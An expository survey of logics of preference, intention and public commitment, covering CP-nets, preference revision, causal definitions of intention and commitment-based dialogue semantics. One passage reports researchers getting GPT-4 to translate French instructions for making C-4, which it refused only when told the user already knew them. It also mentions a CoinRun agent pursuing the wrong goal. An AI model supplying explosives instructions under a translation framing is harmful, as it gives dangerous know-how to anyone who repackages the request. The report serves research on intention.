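A complete ranking soon becomes too long to write down. If flats differ in ten yes-or-no features, Clara has 1,024 kinds of flat to rank. Her preferences probably have a simpler structure. She may prefer a quiet flat whatever else it is like, and care about a parking space only if the station is far away. *CP-nets* (conditional preference networks), which Boutilier and colleagues described in 2004, use this kind of structure. A CP-net has a graph, whose arrows show which features affect the agent's preferences about which others, and a preference table for each feature. Each table entry holds other things being equal, so it compares options that differ only in that feature. If each of the ten features depends on at most one other, the tables need no more than 20 entries.

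### Fish and white wine

Asher and Lascarides explain CP-nets with a game for two diners who must share a meal. A chooses fish or meat, and B chooses white or red wine. The graph has an arrow from food to wine, because both diners' preferences about the wine depend on what they are eating. Food is therefore the *parent* feature of wine. The sign ~ means the diner is indifferent.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
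| Food | fish ≻ meat | fish ~ meat |
| Wine with fish | white ≻ red | white ≻ red |
| Wine with meat | red ≻ white | red ≻ white |

Two principles turn these tables into a ranking of the four meals. A meal that goes against fewer entries ranks higher. If two meals go against equally many, it is worse to go against a preference about a parent feature than one about a feature that depends on it. A's ranking is as follows:

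1. Fish with white wine goes against nothing.
2. Fish with red wine goes against the preference for white wine with fish.
3. Meat with red wine goes against the preference for fish.
4. Meat with white wine goes against the preference for fish and the preference for red wine with meat.

Fish with red wine and meat with red wine each violate one entry, but fish with red ranks higher because food is the parent of wine. A would therefore rather have the wrong wine with fish than the right wine with meat. An agent who disliked a bad match more than she disliked meat would need a different net, one that also has an arrow from wine to food.

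B does not care about the food, so fish with white and meat with red tie for first place in his ranking. The other two meals tie for last.

A can find the joint choice by working out what B will do. He will choose white wine if she orders fish and red if she orders meat. She prefers fish with white to meat with red, so she orders fish and he chooses white. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither would do better by changing their choice alone. A would get meat with white, and B would get fish with red. There is no other equilibrium. If they were having meat with red, for example, A would do better to switch to fish.

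### From the best outcome to an intention

B likes meat with red wine as much as fish with white, but he has no reason to plan for it if he knows that A will order fish. Asher and Lascarides therefore filter the ranking by removing every outcome that the agent believes will not occur. The agent's *CP-solution* is whatever holds in all the best outcomes that remain. For B, the filter removes meat with red wine, which leaves fish with white as his CP-solution. (The 2012 paper explains this by B's expectation that A will choose white wine, but it must mean fish, since A chooses the food.)

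Two default rules connect CP-solutions with intentions. Here G is the game, described by a CP-net for each player:

(G ∧ CP-solution(ψ, G)) > Iψ

(Iψ ∧ the agent is a player in G) > CP-solution(ψ, G)

The rule from preference to intention predicts that B normally intends the two of them to have fish with white wine. The rule from intention to preference is that if an agent intends ψ, then ψ normally holds in all the best outcomes that her beliefs allow. If we know only that a diner intends to order fish, the smallest net that fits this intention has a single entry, fish ≻ not fish. If we later learn that she wants fish only because the meat is off, we can make the entry conditional.

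The filter is meant to prevent wishful planning. Without it, a terminally ill patient who ranks being healthy first would intend to be healthy. But the filter depends on the agent's own beliefs, so it does not stop a gambler who has convinced himself that his number will come up from planning to win. It also removes only outcomes the agent believes will not happen. If she has no belief about whether an outcome will occur, it stays in the ranking, and she plans for it if it ranks first.

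### Insults, praise and missing probabilities

Planning for the best can be expensive when the outcome depends on somebody else. In the game where R and C each choose to insult or praise the other, which Asher and Lascarides call the "put-down" game, both players prefer being praised, whatever they do themselves. Each also prefers to answer an insult with an insult and praise with praise. In R's net, C's move is therefore the parent of her own. The same two principles give her ranking, and it matches her payoffs:

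| Outcome | Preferences of R's that it goes against | R's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both praise | None | 4 |
| R insults, C praises | Answering praise with praise | 3 |
| Both insult | Being praised | 0 |
| R praises, C insults | Being praised, and answering an insult with an insult | −3 |

C's ranking is the same with the roles exchanged. We can find both equilibria from these rankings without using the numbers. Both players praising is an equilibrium, because either would fall from first place to second in their own ranking by switching to an insult. Both insulting is also an equilibrium, because either would fall from third place to last by switching to praise. If only one of them insults, the outcome is not an equilibrium, because that player can move up from second place to first by praising instead. According to Asher and Lascarides, Bonzon showed in 2007 that one can use CP-nets to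 find all the equilibria of a game under quite general conditions.

The ranking is enough for R to choose her move if she knows what C prefers. But C may be what Asher and Lascarides call a "jerk", who prefers to insult R whatever she does, in which case she should insult him too. If she does not know whether he is one, she can only work out the best move for each case. To choose between those moves, she needs the probability p that C will insult her. As we saw earlier, she should praise him only if the chance that he praises her is above 0.75, so p must be below 0.25.

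The CP-net cannot determine this threshold because it records the order of the payoffs but not their size. Suppose that R loses 30 instead of 3 by praising someone who insults R. Both rankings and the net stay the same, but R should now praise only if p is below 1/31.

Under the rule from preference to intention, R may praise C when she should not. As long as she does not believe that C will insult her, mutual praise passes the filter, and she intends it because she ranks it first. Cadilhac and colleagues count an agent as believing something when she gives it a high enough probability. If the modeller sets this threshold at 0.9, R still intends mutual praise when she gives an insult from C a probability of 0.8, even though praising is then worth −1.6 to her on average and insulting is worth 0.6.

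Ignoring unlikely outcomes causes other mistakes. A driver who believes she will not crash filters out the outcomes in which she crashes, and if she finds seat belts uncomfortable, her best remaining outcome is driving without one. A basketball player who throws from beyond the halfway line believes he will miss. The filter removes every outcome in which he scores, so the rule cannot explain why he throws.

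Asher and Lascarides deliberately leave out probabilities because their logic is for rough and ready decisions about what to say next, and they consider expected utility too complex to compute in it. Game theory also requires a player who is unsure of her opponent to assign a probability to every type he might be, each with complete preferences. It has no general principles for choosing which types to consider, and in a conversation there is no limit to what the other person might say. A modeller can start with a CP-net of only one or two entries and assume that the agent is indifferent about everything else. In the put-down game, R could also praise C to see how he responds. If he insults her, it does little harm, and she learns what to expect when more is at stake.

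A modeller can give each attitude a degree between 0 and 1 without fully calculating expected utility. *A graded BDI agent model to represent and reason about preferences* (Casali, Godo and Sierra, 2010) describes María, who is choosing a holiday in Argentina. She desires a mountain resort to degree 0.8 and rejects travelling more than 1,000 km from Buenos Aires to degree 0.7. A mountain resort beyond that distance is therefore both attractive and unattractive to her, and the model records the two degrees separately. It gives each intention a degree that reflects the benefit of reaching the goal and the cost of getting there. Someone has to supply the degrees for this approach, which could also distinguish a mild insult from a ruinous one.

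### When preferences change

A CP-net describes an agent's preferences at one moment. Cadilhac and colleagues give rules for revising it, beginning with changes of belief. Suppose a woman prefers to go shopping by car rather than by bus. She values a successful trip by car at 10 and one by bus at 6, and thinks that either has a 0.9 chance of success. The car is then worth 9 to her and the bus 5.4. If she hears that the car parks are full and lowers the chance for the car to 0.2, the car is worth only 2, and she normally replaces "car ≻ bus" with "bus ≻ car". (The published rule uses the probability that she takes the bus *and* shops, which is close to zero if she expects to drive. The relevant probability is that she shops *if* she takes the bus.)

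The net requires only that the car's value be higher than the bus's, so a value of 30 fits it as well as 10. If it is 30, the car is still worth 6 after the bad news, and she has no reason to change her preference. Cadilhac and colleagues acknowledge that CP-nets do not record how much an agent prefers one outcome to another, which is one reason their rule is only a default. Even if she still prefers to drive, the filter can stop her from acting on that preference once she believes she will not find a space.

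A new preference may also contradict the old ones. In Cadilhac and colleagues' method, the agent first gives up as few old preferences as possible and then adds the new one. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries, and then comes to prefer cherries to apples. She can become consistent again by reversing either of her old preferences. Since nothing favours one repair over the other, the method keeps only the old preferences that survive both. Neither does, so she is left with only the preference for cherries over apples. The graph often breaks such ties, because an agent gives up preferences about dependent features first. A diner would give up a preference about wine before one about food.

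#### Turmeric and other surprises

Some changes begin with a discovery. In the example that Cadilhac and colleagues use, a woman prefers fish to soup and coffee to tea. One day she eats a delicious soup, asks what is in it and learns about turmeric. Her revised net has these entries:

- coffee ≻ tea
- turmeric ≻ no turmeric
- with turmeric: soup ≻ fish
- without turmeric: fish ≻ soup

She still prefers fish in the only circumstances she knew when she formed that preference. Standard decision theory uses a fixed reward function over outcomes that the modeller lists in advance. It cannot represent this change, because the list has grown and fish is no longer at the top. "Turmeric" in the net has to mean that there is turmeric in the kitchen. If it meant turmeric in the dish, the second entry would imply that she likes turmeric on fish, but in the story she thinks the two do not go together.

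The method explains what happens to her other preferences after the discovery, but does not predict the discovery or whether she will like turmeric. Until she tastes the soup, the net wrongly predicts that she will order fish the next time both are on the menu. Settlers players regularly face the same problem. One player may offer wood for clay now and promise wheat later, provided the other does not block her. Nobody can list every such offer beforehand, so players have to plan with the options they have thought of and revise when a new one comes up.

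Leask's doctoral thesis, *GROVE*, applies a similar procedure to whole sequences of actions. For example, a Mars rover that intends to collect several rocks notices another one on the way. The model combines the rover's plans in every possible order, discards the combinations the rover cannot carry out, and chooses the one the rover most prefers from the rest. If the rover has no room for the extra rock, it may have to leave another behind. The rover drops its intention to collect the rock if it turns out to be the tip of a huge boulder, and its intention to put a rock in the collection bin if that rock falls in by accident. Considering every combination may take too long, so Leask adds a version that examines only a sample.

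#### The smoker's three nets

Tastes can change without any discovery or change of belief. The smoker who wants both cigarettes and a peaceful life believes throughout that smoking leads to nagging, but her net changes twice.

| | Preference about peace | Preference about smoking |
|---|---|---|
| At first | peace ≻ nagging | smoking ≻ not smoking |
| After deciding that peace matters more | peace ≻ nagging | in peace: not smoking ≻ smoking; when nagged: smoking ≻ not smoking |
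| Months later | peace ≻ nagging | not smoking ≻ smoking |

At first, she most likes smoking in peace, but the filter removes that outcome. Smoking with nagging and peace without cigarettes are then tied for first place, so the rule does not predict whether she will smoke. Once she has decided that peace matters more, she intends not to smoke, and she still intends this months later. We can distinguish these two stages only when she cannot have peace, for example if her friends nag her about something else. She then smokes in the middle stage but not in the last. The model represents the loss of her craving as a new entry in the table and does not explain its cause.

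#### The holiday and the market

People sometimes have to decide what to do when they expect their preferences to change. Cadilhac and colleagues take two such cases from Wolfgang Spohn. In the first, a man wants to go on holiday and can book it now or wait until morning. If he waits, there is only a 50% chance that he will still think it worth the price. In the second, he is at a market and believes nothing there is worth buying. He can ignore the hawkers or listen to them, and if he listens, there is a 50% chance they will talk him into buying something.

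In both cases the agent can act on his present preference or take an even chance of losing it. The two decision trees have the same structure and rewards, so solving them must give the same choice. But it seems sensible to risk a change of preference in the holiday case, by waiting to book, and to avoid one in the other case, by ignoring the hawkers.

Cadilhac and colleagues distinguish the cases by adding a preference for being reasonable over impulsive. In the holiday net, if the man is reasonable and wants to buy, he prefers to wait. In the market net, if he is reasonable and does not want to buy, he prefers not to listen.

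These nets give the right answers, but only because the modeller manually entered the preferences for waiting and for not listening. The nets don't derive these from the preference for being reasonable. A decision theorist could also distinguish the cases by describing the outcomes more fully, so that a holiday booked on impulse has a lower reward than one booked after a night's sleep. The examples do show that the man cares about how he comes to make his purchases, which a list of final purchases leaves out.

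### Intended effects and side effects

The rule from preference to intention also predicts intentions that people do not have. Suppose A knows that cooking fish will make the kitchen smell, and does not care either way. If the net has a feature for the smell, the smell is present in all the best outcomes that A believes possible, so the rule implies that she normally intends it. Earlier logics had the same problem with the dentist's patient. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) lists four principles that each cause this problem, one of which is that an agent who intends something also intends whatever it logically entails. Asher and Lascarides's intention operator satisfies that principle.

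Causal definitions identify an agent's intentions from why she chose her action. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) represents the agent's situation with equations that specify how each variable depends on others. We can then set the value of one variable and compute what else would change. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if she would have acted differently if her action had not affected that outcome.

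*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea and illustrates it with Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. To test whether he intends an outcome, we guarantee that outcome whatever he does and check whether leaving the garage alone becomes at least as good for him. Suppose the payment is worth 10 to Bob, the garage is worth 4, and he does not care about the car.

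| | Burning the garage | Leaving it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing guaranteed | 6 | 0 |
| Payment guaranteed | 6 | 10 |
| Destruction of the car guaranteed | 6 | 0 |

Bob intends to collect the money, because he would have no reason to start a fire if he got the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. The result is the same if he feels sorry for Alice and the loss of her car lowers his utility by 1. When the car will be destroyed anyway, burning the garage has utility 5 and leaving it alone has utility −1, so he still prefers to start the fire.

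Some actions have several reasons. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, and either death alone would be enough to make him do it. Guaranteeing only one of the deaths leaves him with a reason to plant the bomb. The full definition therefore considers sets of outcomes. An agent who does a intends every outcome in a set Y if, for some alternative a′,

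EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with Y fixed as a would make it)

and no smaller part of Y is enough to satisfy this. Louis intends both deaths. If he wanted only Rufus dead, then Rufus's death would be enough by itself, and Sibella's would be a side effect.

The test also explains why means differ from side effects, which Rao and Georgeff's logic does not. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that has to acquire beans and operate an espresso machine to fetch coffee. If it were guaranteed to have the beans, it could skip acquiring them, so it intends to acquire them. It could not skip anything if the smell of coffee were guaranteed, so it does not intend the smell. Ward and colleagues also prove that agents intentionally cause only outcomes that they believe their decision affects. Ann therefore does not intend rain in Paris, even if she buttons her coat just before it starts.

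Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending to bring about a particular outcome lacks this property, because it selects the best outcome the agent considers possible. Ward and colleagues give the counterexample of a program that recommends videos and gets its highest reward when a user falls asleep with the app running. Although the program cannot make anyone fall asleep, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that it intends only the watching that happens while the user sleeps, not the watching that its recommendations cause. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the opposite result in both cases.

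#### What the modeller has to choose

Whether an agent counts as intending an outcome can depend on which variables the modeller chooses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track. The side track leads back to the five, so diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits a man standing on the side track and stops. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person who pulls the lever intends the collision but not the death. If it has one variable for both, she intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this, and suggest using the single variable for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. However, people who describe the case differently cannot use the definition to settle their dispute.

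The modeller must also choose which alternatives to compare an action with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is another job at the same pay that would please his parents, he intends only to impress her.

Requiring the smallest possible set can exclude outcomes that should count as intended. A student studies to get good grades, which will also get her a job. She values the grades and the job at 10 each and studying at −1. She would have no reason to study if good grades were guaranteed, because the job would follow, but she would still study for the grades if only the job were guaranteed. By the definition, she therefore intends to get the grades but not the job, although she wants both equally. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner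 solve this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her, so that the grades are no longer both a means and an end. Ward and colleagues also require the smallest set, so their definition needs a similar change.

These definitions concern the intention *with which* someone acts. They do not describe a plan that Ann has settled on for next spring but has not begun to carry out. Such plans are the main subject of Bratman's work and of the planning logics.

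#### Testing for intentions without knowing the utilities

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test of intention for when we do not know an agent's beliefs or utilities. We guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. They apply the test to programs trained to play CoinRun, a video game with a coin at the right-hand end of each level. One program keeps running to the end even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so it did not intend to get the coin. Another, trained with coins in many different places, stops heading for the end once the coin is within reach, so it did intend to get the coin.

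The behavioural and original definitions agree if the agent always responds optimally to changes in its situation and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so, but real systems may not meet these conditions. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. By the behavioural definition, this change implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed. A better explanation may be that the added sentence alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about. In that case the researchers changed its beliefs as well as the outcome, and the test cannot distinguish the effects of these two changes.

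Some learning programs may have no beliefs about outcomes to change. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers Duff's legal definition, under which someone intends an outcome if she wants it, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. A program that has only learned which action to take in each situation might want an outcome, in the sense that its training rewarded that outcome, but it has no model for judging whether its action will cause it. The behavioural test can still be useful for such programs, and *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition partly because it relies on behaviour. The paper applies the definition to a program's design, to determine whether the program was built that way in order to cause an outcome.

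### Acting against one's own ranking

Suppose the smoker has decided that peace matters more, still thinks so, and lights a cigarette anyway. Philosophers call this weakness of will. Asher and Lascarides's rules allow it, because they are defaults, but do not predict it. An observer who uses the rule from intention to preference will also wrongly conclude from her intention to smoke that smoking is part of the best outcome she believes she can get.

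The causal definitions fit her case less well. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an action as intended only if its expected utility is at least as high as that of every alternative. Smoking has a lower utility for her than not smoking, so their definition implies that she did not intend to smoke, even though she went to the shop, bought the cigarettes and looked for a lighter. Ward and colleagues' definition implies that she did not intend any of the effects either. Not smoking is already at least as good for her before we guarantee any effects, so the smallest set of effects we need to guarantee is empty. The same happens when two options are equally good and we compare only those two.

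*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which measures the intentions of artificial agents with an "intention quotient", mentions that people can intend one thing while believing another to be better, but says that such cases do not affect the function of an intention. This is reasonable for a program built to maximise a known reward, but a model of a smoker who ranks not smoking above smoking has to explain why her intention to smoke still guides her search for a lighter.

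A modeller could say that her craving has temporarily changed her preferences, so smoking has the highest utility when she lights the cigarette and every definition counts it as intended. But this makes her indistinguishable from someone who has changed her mind about whether peace is worth the sacrifice. To tell them apart, we need to know more than what she does at that moment. If she throws her cigarettes away every morning because she expects to want one in the evening, she is protecting her morning preferences from her evening ones, like the man who refuses to listen to the hawkers.

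## Recording what an agent is publicly committed to

Once the smoker announces that she is giving up cigarettes, her friends can hold her to it whether or not she meant it, even though they cannot see what she prefers. The philosopher Charles Hamblin, writing in the 1970s and 1980s, treated public commitment to what one says as a basic effect of speaking.

A modeller can keep a record of each speaker's commitments and add to it with every utterance. *Commitments, beliefs and expectations in conversation* (Van der Leer, 2026) describes a version by Farkas and Bruce in which each participant has a set of propositions, and a proposition in everyone's set becomes part of their common ground. Bart Geurts distinguishes commitments that have an endpoint from those that do not. Ann's promise to be home by noon commits her only until noon. If she says that the last train leaves at noon, she has to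 keep acting consistently with that being true, and defend it if challenged.

### Why an assertion is not a belief

In 1979, Kent Bach and Robert Harnish defined asserting something as expressing the belief that it is true and the intention that the hearer believe it too. Lies fit this definition, because a liar expresses a belief she does not have and wants the hearer to adopt it. Van der Leer collects cases that do not fit. In one, a trader in Marrakech tells a tourist that a souvenir costs 100 dirham. Both know that he will take less, so he is not trying to make her believe what he says. But he has made an opening offer, so he can hardly ask for 150 a minute later.

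The definition also counts some things as assertions when they are not. For example, a professor asked to recommend a student might write only that he has nice handwriting. She expresses the belief that he is unsuitable and intends the reader to share it, which meets the definition. But if someone accuses her of saying he is unsuitable, she can truthfully answer that she was careful not to say that.

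Asher and Lascarides point out that a Settlers player who denies having clay gives a negative answer even to an opponent who knows she holds two clay cards. That opponent still learns what she has told everyone at the table. He would learn nothing from her reply if an assertion were only evidence of a belief.

Sometimes a person asks a question only to get a public commitment from the other speaker. In *Dynamics of Public Commitments in Dialogue*, Venant and Asher (2015) imagine someone who asks "Did you eat all of my cookies?" though he knows the answer and expects a lie. The reply will not change his beliefs, but he asks because a confession would settle the matter and he could use a denial later.

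Philosophers who accept commitments disagree about what an assertion commits the speaker to. Van der Leer takes it to be the truth of what is said, while Sven Lauer takes it to be acting as if one believed it. Lauer's view easily explains why "It is raining, but I don't believe it is raining" sounds contradictory, but it has more trouble with the difference between "The buffet is open" and "I believe that the buffet is open". If believing that one believes something amounts to believing it, both sentences commit the speaker to the same thing on this view. Yet the first is clearly stronger, since a guest who was told it and then found the doors locked would have more reason to complain.

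### One speaker, two audiences

Asher and Lascarides take their main example from *Grounding and the expression of belief* (Gaudou, Herzig and Longin, 2006). While C is out of earshot, A tells B that C is stupid, and B agrees. Then C comes within earshot, and A tells B that C is smart. If B accepts this too, a theory that equates what the two have established with what they mutually believe implies that A believes C is both stupid and smart. The theory therefore wrongly treats A as irrational, when he is only two-faced.

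The commitment operator P avoids this conclusion because it does not obey D, so a speaker's commitments can contradict each other. Like belief, P obeys K, 4 and 5.

A public commitment is also relative to an audience. Let s be "C is stupid", and treat "C is smart" as ¬s. Since A is the speaker throughout, we can write P{A,B} for what A is committed to before the group of A and B.

1. A's first remark gives P{A,B} s.
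2. A's last remark, which C also hears, gives P{A,B,C} ¬s.
3. A commitment to a group is also a commitment to every smaller group within it, so P{A,B} ¬s.
4. Steps 1 and 3 together give P{A,B} (s ∧ ¬s).

The third step does not work in the other direction. C never heard the first remark, so A is not committed to it in front of C.

We can now apply Sincerity, the default rule that speakers believe what they have committed themselves to.

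| Hearer | What A is committed to before this hearer | What the hearer may infer |
|---|---|---|
| B | C is stupid, and C is smart | Not everything A said is sincere |
| C | C is smart | A believes that C is smart |

For B, the rule would first yield that A believes s ∧ ¬s. Beliefs satisfy D, so this is impossible and B does not infer it. The rule also applies to s and to ¬s separately. B could consistently draw either conclusion alone, but he has no reason to prefer one, so he infers neither. A may think that C is stupid or that C is smart, or may have no opinion.

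The clay player's commitments are consistent, so nobody could detect her lie from the record alone. Only someone who knows what cards she holds could tell that she is insincere.

Someone who contradicts himself may also have changed his mind. In another of Asher and Lascarides's dialogues, A says that it is raining, B says that it isn't, and A replies, "Oh, you're right." A has contradicted himself, but he has withdrawn his first claim and is committed only to the second. To tell the two cases apart, Asher and Lascarides represent how each utterance relates to earlier ones. A's reply accepts B's correction and so corrects his own first remark. In the other dialogue, A's praise of C has no such connection to his earlier insult, because he does not want C to know about the insult. He therefore remains committed to both remarks.

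Allowing contradictions by dropping D has a serious drawback, because contradictory commitments before B then commit A to everything, including both that C is a giraffe and that C is not. Sincerity then supports opposite conclusions on every subject. If A also told B where he had parked the car, B can no longer use the rule to infer that A believes it. In real life, B would probably trust A less about C but still look for the car where A said it was.

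### Joint commitment and mutual belief

After B agrees that C is stupid, A and B are *jointly committed* to it, meaning that each is committed to it towards the other. People can become jointly committed without saying "I agree". In another of Asher and Lascarides's examples, A says that Max fell and B says that John pushed him. B is explaining the fall, which makes sense only if Max fell, so B is committed to that too. Lascarides and Asher (2009), in *Agreement, Disputes and Commitments in Dialogue*, therefore define agreement as whatever follows from both speakers' commitments.

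*Mutual belief* requires much more. A and B must both believe that C is stupid, each must believe that the other believes it, each must believe that the other believes *that*, and so on without end. Asher and Lascarides prove that joint commitment normally leads to mutual belief:

1. By Sincerity, A and B each believe what they are jointly committed to.
2. Each knows that the other reasons by the same rules, so each can work out that the other believes it.
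3. The same reasoning supports each further level, and a principle of induction covers all of them at once.

The proof uses Sincerity in its first step, so its conclusion also holds only by default. If B agreed with A only to be polite, the two are jointly committed to the claim that C is stupid without mutually believing it. After A praises C, the proof fails even for a hearer who knows nothing about B's motives, because Sincerity is blocked for A.

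Gaudou and colleagues use an operator for what a group has publicly accepted, which they call *grounded*. In their version of the story, agent 0 privately believes that agent 2 is smart but tells agent 1 the opposite, and agent 1 confirms it. Agent 2 then joins them, agent 0 says that agent 2 is smart, and the others accept this. Three incompatible-looking facts now hold together:

- agent 0 believes that agent 2 is smart
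- agents 0 and 1 have accepted that agent 2 is not smart
- all three agents have accepted that agent 2 is smart

Gaudou and colleagues can keep axiom D for each group because what a group accepts does not automatically pass to its subgroups. Agent 1 knows what both groups have accepted and can see that the two conflict, but the conflict does not commit anyone to unrelated claims. The logic can therefore represent people who say different things to different audiences, but not a politician who contradicts himself within one speech, because it forbids a speaker to have expressed both a belief and its opposite before the same group. Asher and Lascarides's operator can represent the politician's speech, but it commits him to everything.

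A group can also accept something that its members do not believe. Gaudou and colleagues compare their notion with Raimo Tuomela's idea of group belief, in which a group can hold a view that none of its members really believes. For example, a committee might publicly accept that its chairman did an excellent job while every member privately doubts it.

### Commitments to preferences and intentions

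People also commit themselves to preferences. In a Settlers game that Asher and Lascarides quote, William asks for a sheep or a wheat and mentions that he has too much wood. Cat replies, "i can give you a wheat." Her reply commits her to preferring to receive wood rather than not and, if she gets wood, to preferring to give wheat over sheep. It does not commit her to any preference about what to give if she gets no wood. Her actual preferences may also differ from the ones she has shown, for example if she has plenty of wood and wants William's supply to run out.

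When an agent publicly commits to a preference or an intention, Asher and Lascarides's default rules add it to the hearer's model of her if it is consistent with what the model already contains. If she commits to an intention, the rules also add the matching preference. These inferences can fail as easily as Sincerity about beliefs, because someone who says she intends to repay a loan is committed to having that intention, P(Iφ), even if she does not have it.

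Intentions and promises also end differently. If Ann secretly decides not to come home by noon, she no longer intends to, but her family can still hold her to her promise until noon or until they release her. The discharge rule for intentions instead concerns what Ann believes.

Schlöder, Venant and Asher, in *Aligning intentions*, define publicised intentions in terms of commitment. Since hearers cannot observe a speaker's intentions, they propose to work only with what the speaker makes public. Announcing an intention that φ means committing oneself to φ's being true at some time:

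P◇φ

Schlöder and colleagues acknowledge that this formula also represents the claim that φ will happen, so a weather forecaster who says that it will rain tomorrow would publicly intend the rain. They reply that the difference between announcing an intention and making such a claim is smaller than it seems, because someone who announces an intention in effect claims that she will bring φ about unless something unexpected happens. But the formula omits the agent's role in bringing φ about, which distinguishes Ann's trip from the rain in Paris.

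Their logic of time makes the problem worse because whatever is true now also counts as true at some time. Anyone committed to φ is therefore also committed to ◇φ, so a boy who admits that the vase is broken would count as publicly intending it to be broken. The definition needs an extra condition, for example that the speaker is committed to causing φ by her own action.

Schlöder and colleagues have a better account of rejection. Asserting p commits a speaker to p, while rejecting p commits a speaker to *not* committing to p, which is weaker than asserting ¬p. In an example they take from Grice, one person says that X or Y will be elected, and another answers, "That's not so; X or Y or Z will be elected." The second speaker only refuses to rule out Z; he does not claim that X and Y will both lose.

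Schlöder and colleagues also try to explain why hearers usually adopt the intentions that speakers announce. Their explanation requires commitments to satisfy D as well as 4 and 5, which rules out some kinds of bad faith, such as denying that one made a claim or claiming to have said something one never said. They prove that if B has publicly understood A's announced goal, B normally becomes committed to the goal too. But the proof also assumes that each speaker intends to reach agreement with the other on every issue they raise. This is a strong assumption for a game of Settlers, where a player can understand that her opponent wants clay without wanting to help him get it.

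### What should a message mean?

The choice between beliefs and commitments matters in practice for software agents. If programs from different companies trade with each other, their designers need to agree on what a message means and when a program has misused it.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) defined messages by the sender's mental state. As Gaudou and colleagues report, a program may *inform* another that φ only if it believes φ and does not believe that the other already has an opinion about φ. The intended effect is that the receiver comes to believe φ. A designer who can inspect a program's stored beliefs can check whether it follows the rule and use the beliefs to help predict what it will do next, but a competitor cannot inspect them. If a program in an online game falsely reports that it has no clay, it breaks the rule, but the other programs cannot prove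 this from the message. They also cannot rely on the intended effect, because no sender controls what a receiver believes. The abstract of *A logical framework for grounding-based dialogue analysis* credits Singh (from 1998 onwards) and others with the objection that such definitions assume too much about agents' minds.

Singh and others define messages by commitments instead. A bookseller's offer then means that the bookseller is committed to delivering the book if the customer pays. Anyone with a transcript of the messages and a record of payments and deliveries can check whether the bookseller complied.

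Singh, in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, separates commitments about what is true, which he calls *dialectical*, from *practical* commitments to bring something about. A stock quote could be either a statement of the price or an undertaking to sell at it. Singh writes C(r, u) for a commitment to u on condition r. If a pharmacy is committed to delivering medicine when a customer pays and shows a prescription, then once she has shown the prescription, it is committed to delivering when she pays. After it delivers, the commitment is no longer active:

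u → ¬C(r, u)

This discharge rule suits deliveries, but Singh also applies it to dialectical commitments. If Ben says that he has no clay and this is true, his commitment lapses at once. This makes sense if a commitment is a burden of proof, which a speaker no longer has once the claim is established. But if Ben later says that he had clay all along, we want his earlier statement to still be on the record, as it would be on Geurts's view.

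Singh also requires commitments to be consistent, which A's remarks about C are not. The discharge rule already prevents both from being active commitments, because C is either stupid or not, so one remark is true and the commitment to it lapses. A modeller who wants to record both can drop the discharge and consistency rules, because each of Singh's rules corresponds to a separate condition on the model. If she also drops the rule that combines two commitments into one, A is committed to s and to ¬s but not to their conjunction, so the claim about giraffes does not follow. But this also blocks some ordinary inferences. For example, a speaker committed to "Ben has clay" and to "Ben has wheat" would not be committed to "Ben has clay and wheat".

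Geurts starts from commitments because he thinks people talk mainly to coordinate their actions, and commitments help with this because others can plan around them. If Ann has promised to be home by noon, her family can start cooking at half past eleven without knowing anything about her state of mind.

A record of commitments is not enough to explain why the clay player lied or to predict that she will soon use her clay, because it has the same entry for her as for a player who really has no clay. It also omits what the professor conveyed about her student, because she was careful not to commit herself to it.

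#### Combining the two

Gaudou and colleagues keep beliefs and intentions in their logic but define messages by what agents have *expressed*. An agent can inform others that φ only if it has not yet said whether it believes φ and the others have not yet taken a position on φ. The group then accepts that the agent has expressed the belief and the intention that the others share it. Members may privately think that the agent lied, but they cannot deny that it has committed itself. An observer can check all these conditions from the conversation. Asher and Lascarides go further by adding default rules for inferring private attitudes from commitments, so their conclusions about the agent's mind are only provisional.

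Speech Act Logic, from van der Leer's master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, represents commitments, beliefs and expectations in one system. Suppose Ben tells Ann that he has no clay. This has several effects:

- Ben becomes committed to having no clay. Van der Leer calls this the *performative* update.
- Ben and Ann now believe that he has made the commitment, and Ann may also come to believe that he has no clay. This is the *informative* update.
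- The replies that each expects from the other change.

Speech Act Logic represents expectations by a *commitment space*, which contains the current state of the conversation and the states it may develop into. Van der Leer adapts this from work by Ariel Cohen and Manfred Krifka. In their system, any move outside the space requires the speakers to go back and retract something. Van der Leer objects that this treats different kinds of unexpected moves alike. Suppose Ben says that he has no clay. If Ann answers, "Yes, you do," she is uncooperative, because a cooperative hearer would accept Ben's claim, but she is entitled to disagree. If Ben then says that he has clay, he violates his own commitment. Speech Act Logic therefore distinguishes moves that are possible, moves that break no commitment, and moves that are also cooperative.

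The thesis applies the system to assertions and to yes-or-no questions. Expecting people to honour their commitments is different from predicting what they will do. To predict that the clay player will use her clay, a modeller still has to assign preferences and a plan to her.

### Disagreements about what someone said

So far we have assumed that everyone knows what a speaker is committed to, but people can disagree about this. In an example from Venant and Asher, a man says that the shop will be closed by the time he gets back from his piano lesson, and that there is no more beer. His companion refuses to go and get any. The man says he never asked, and his companion insists that he did.

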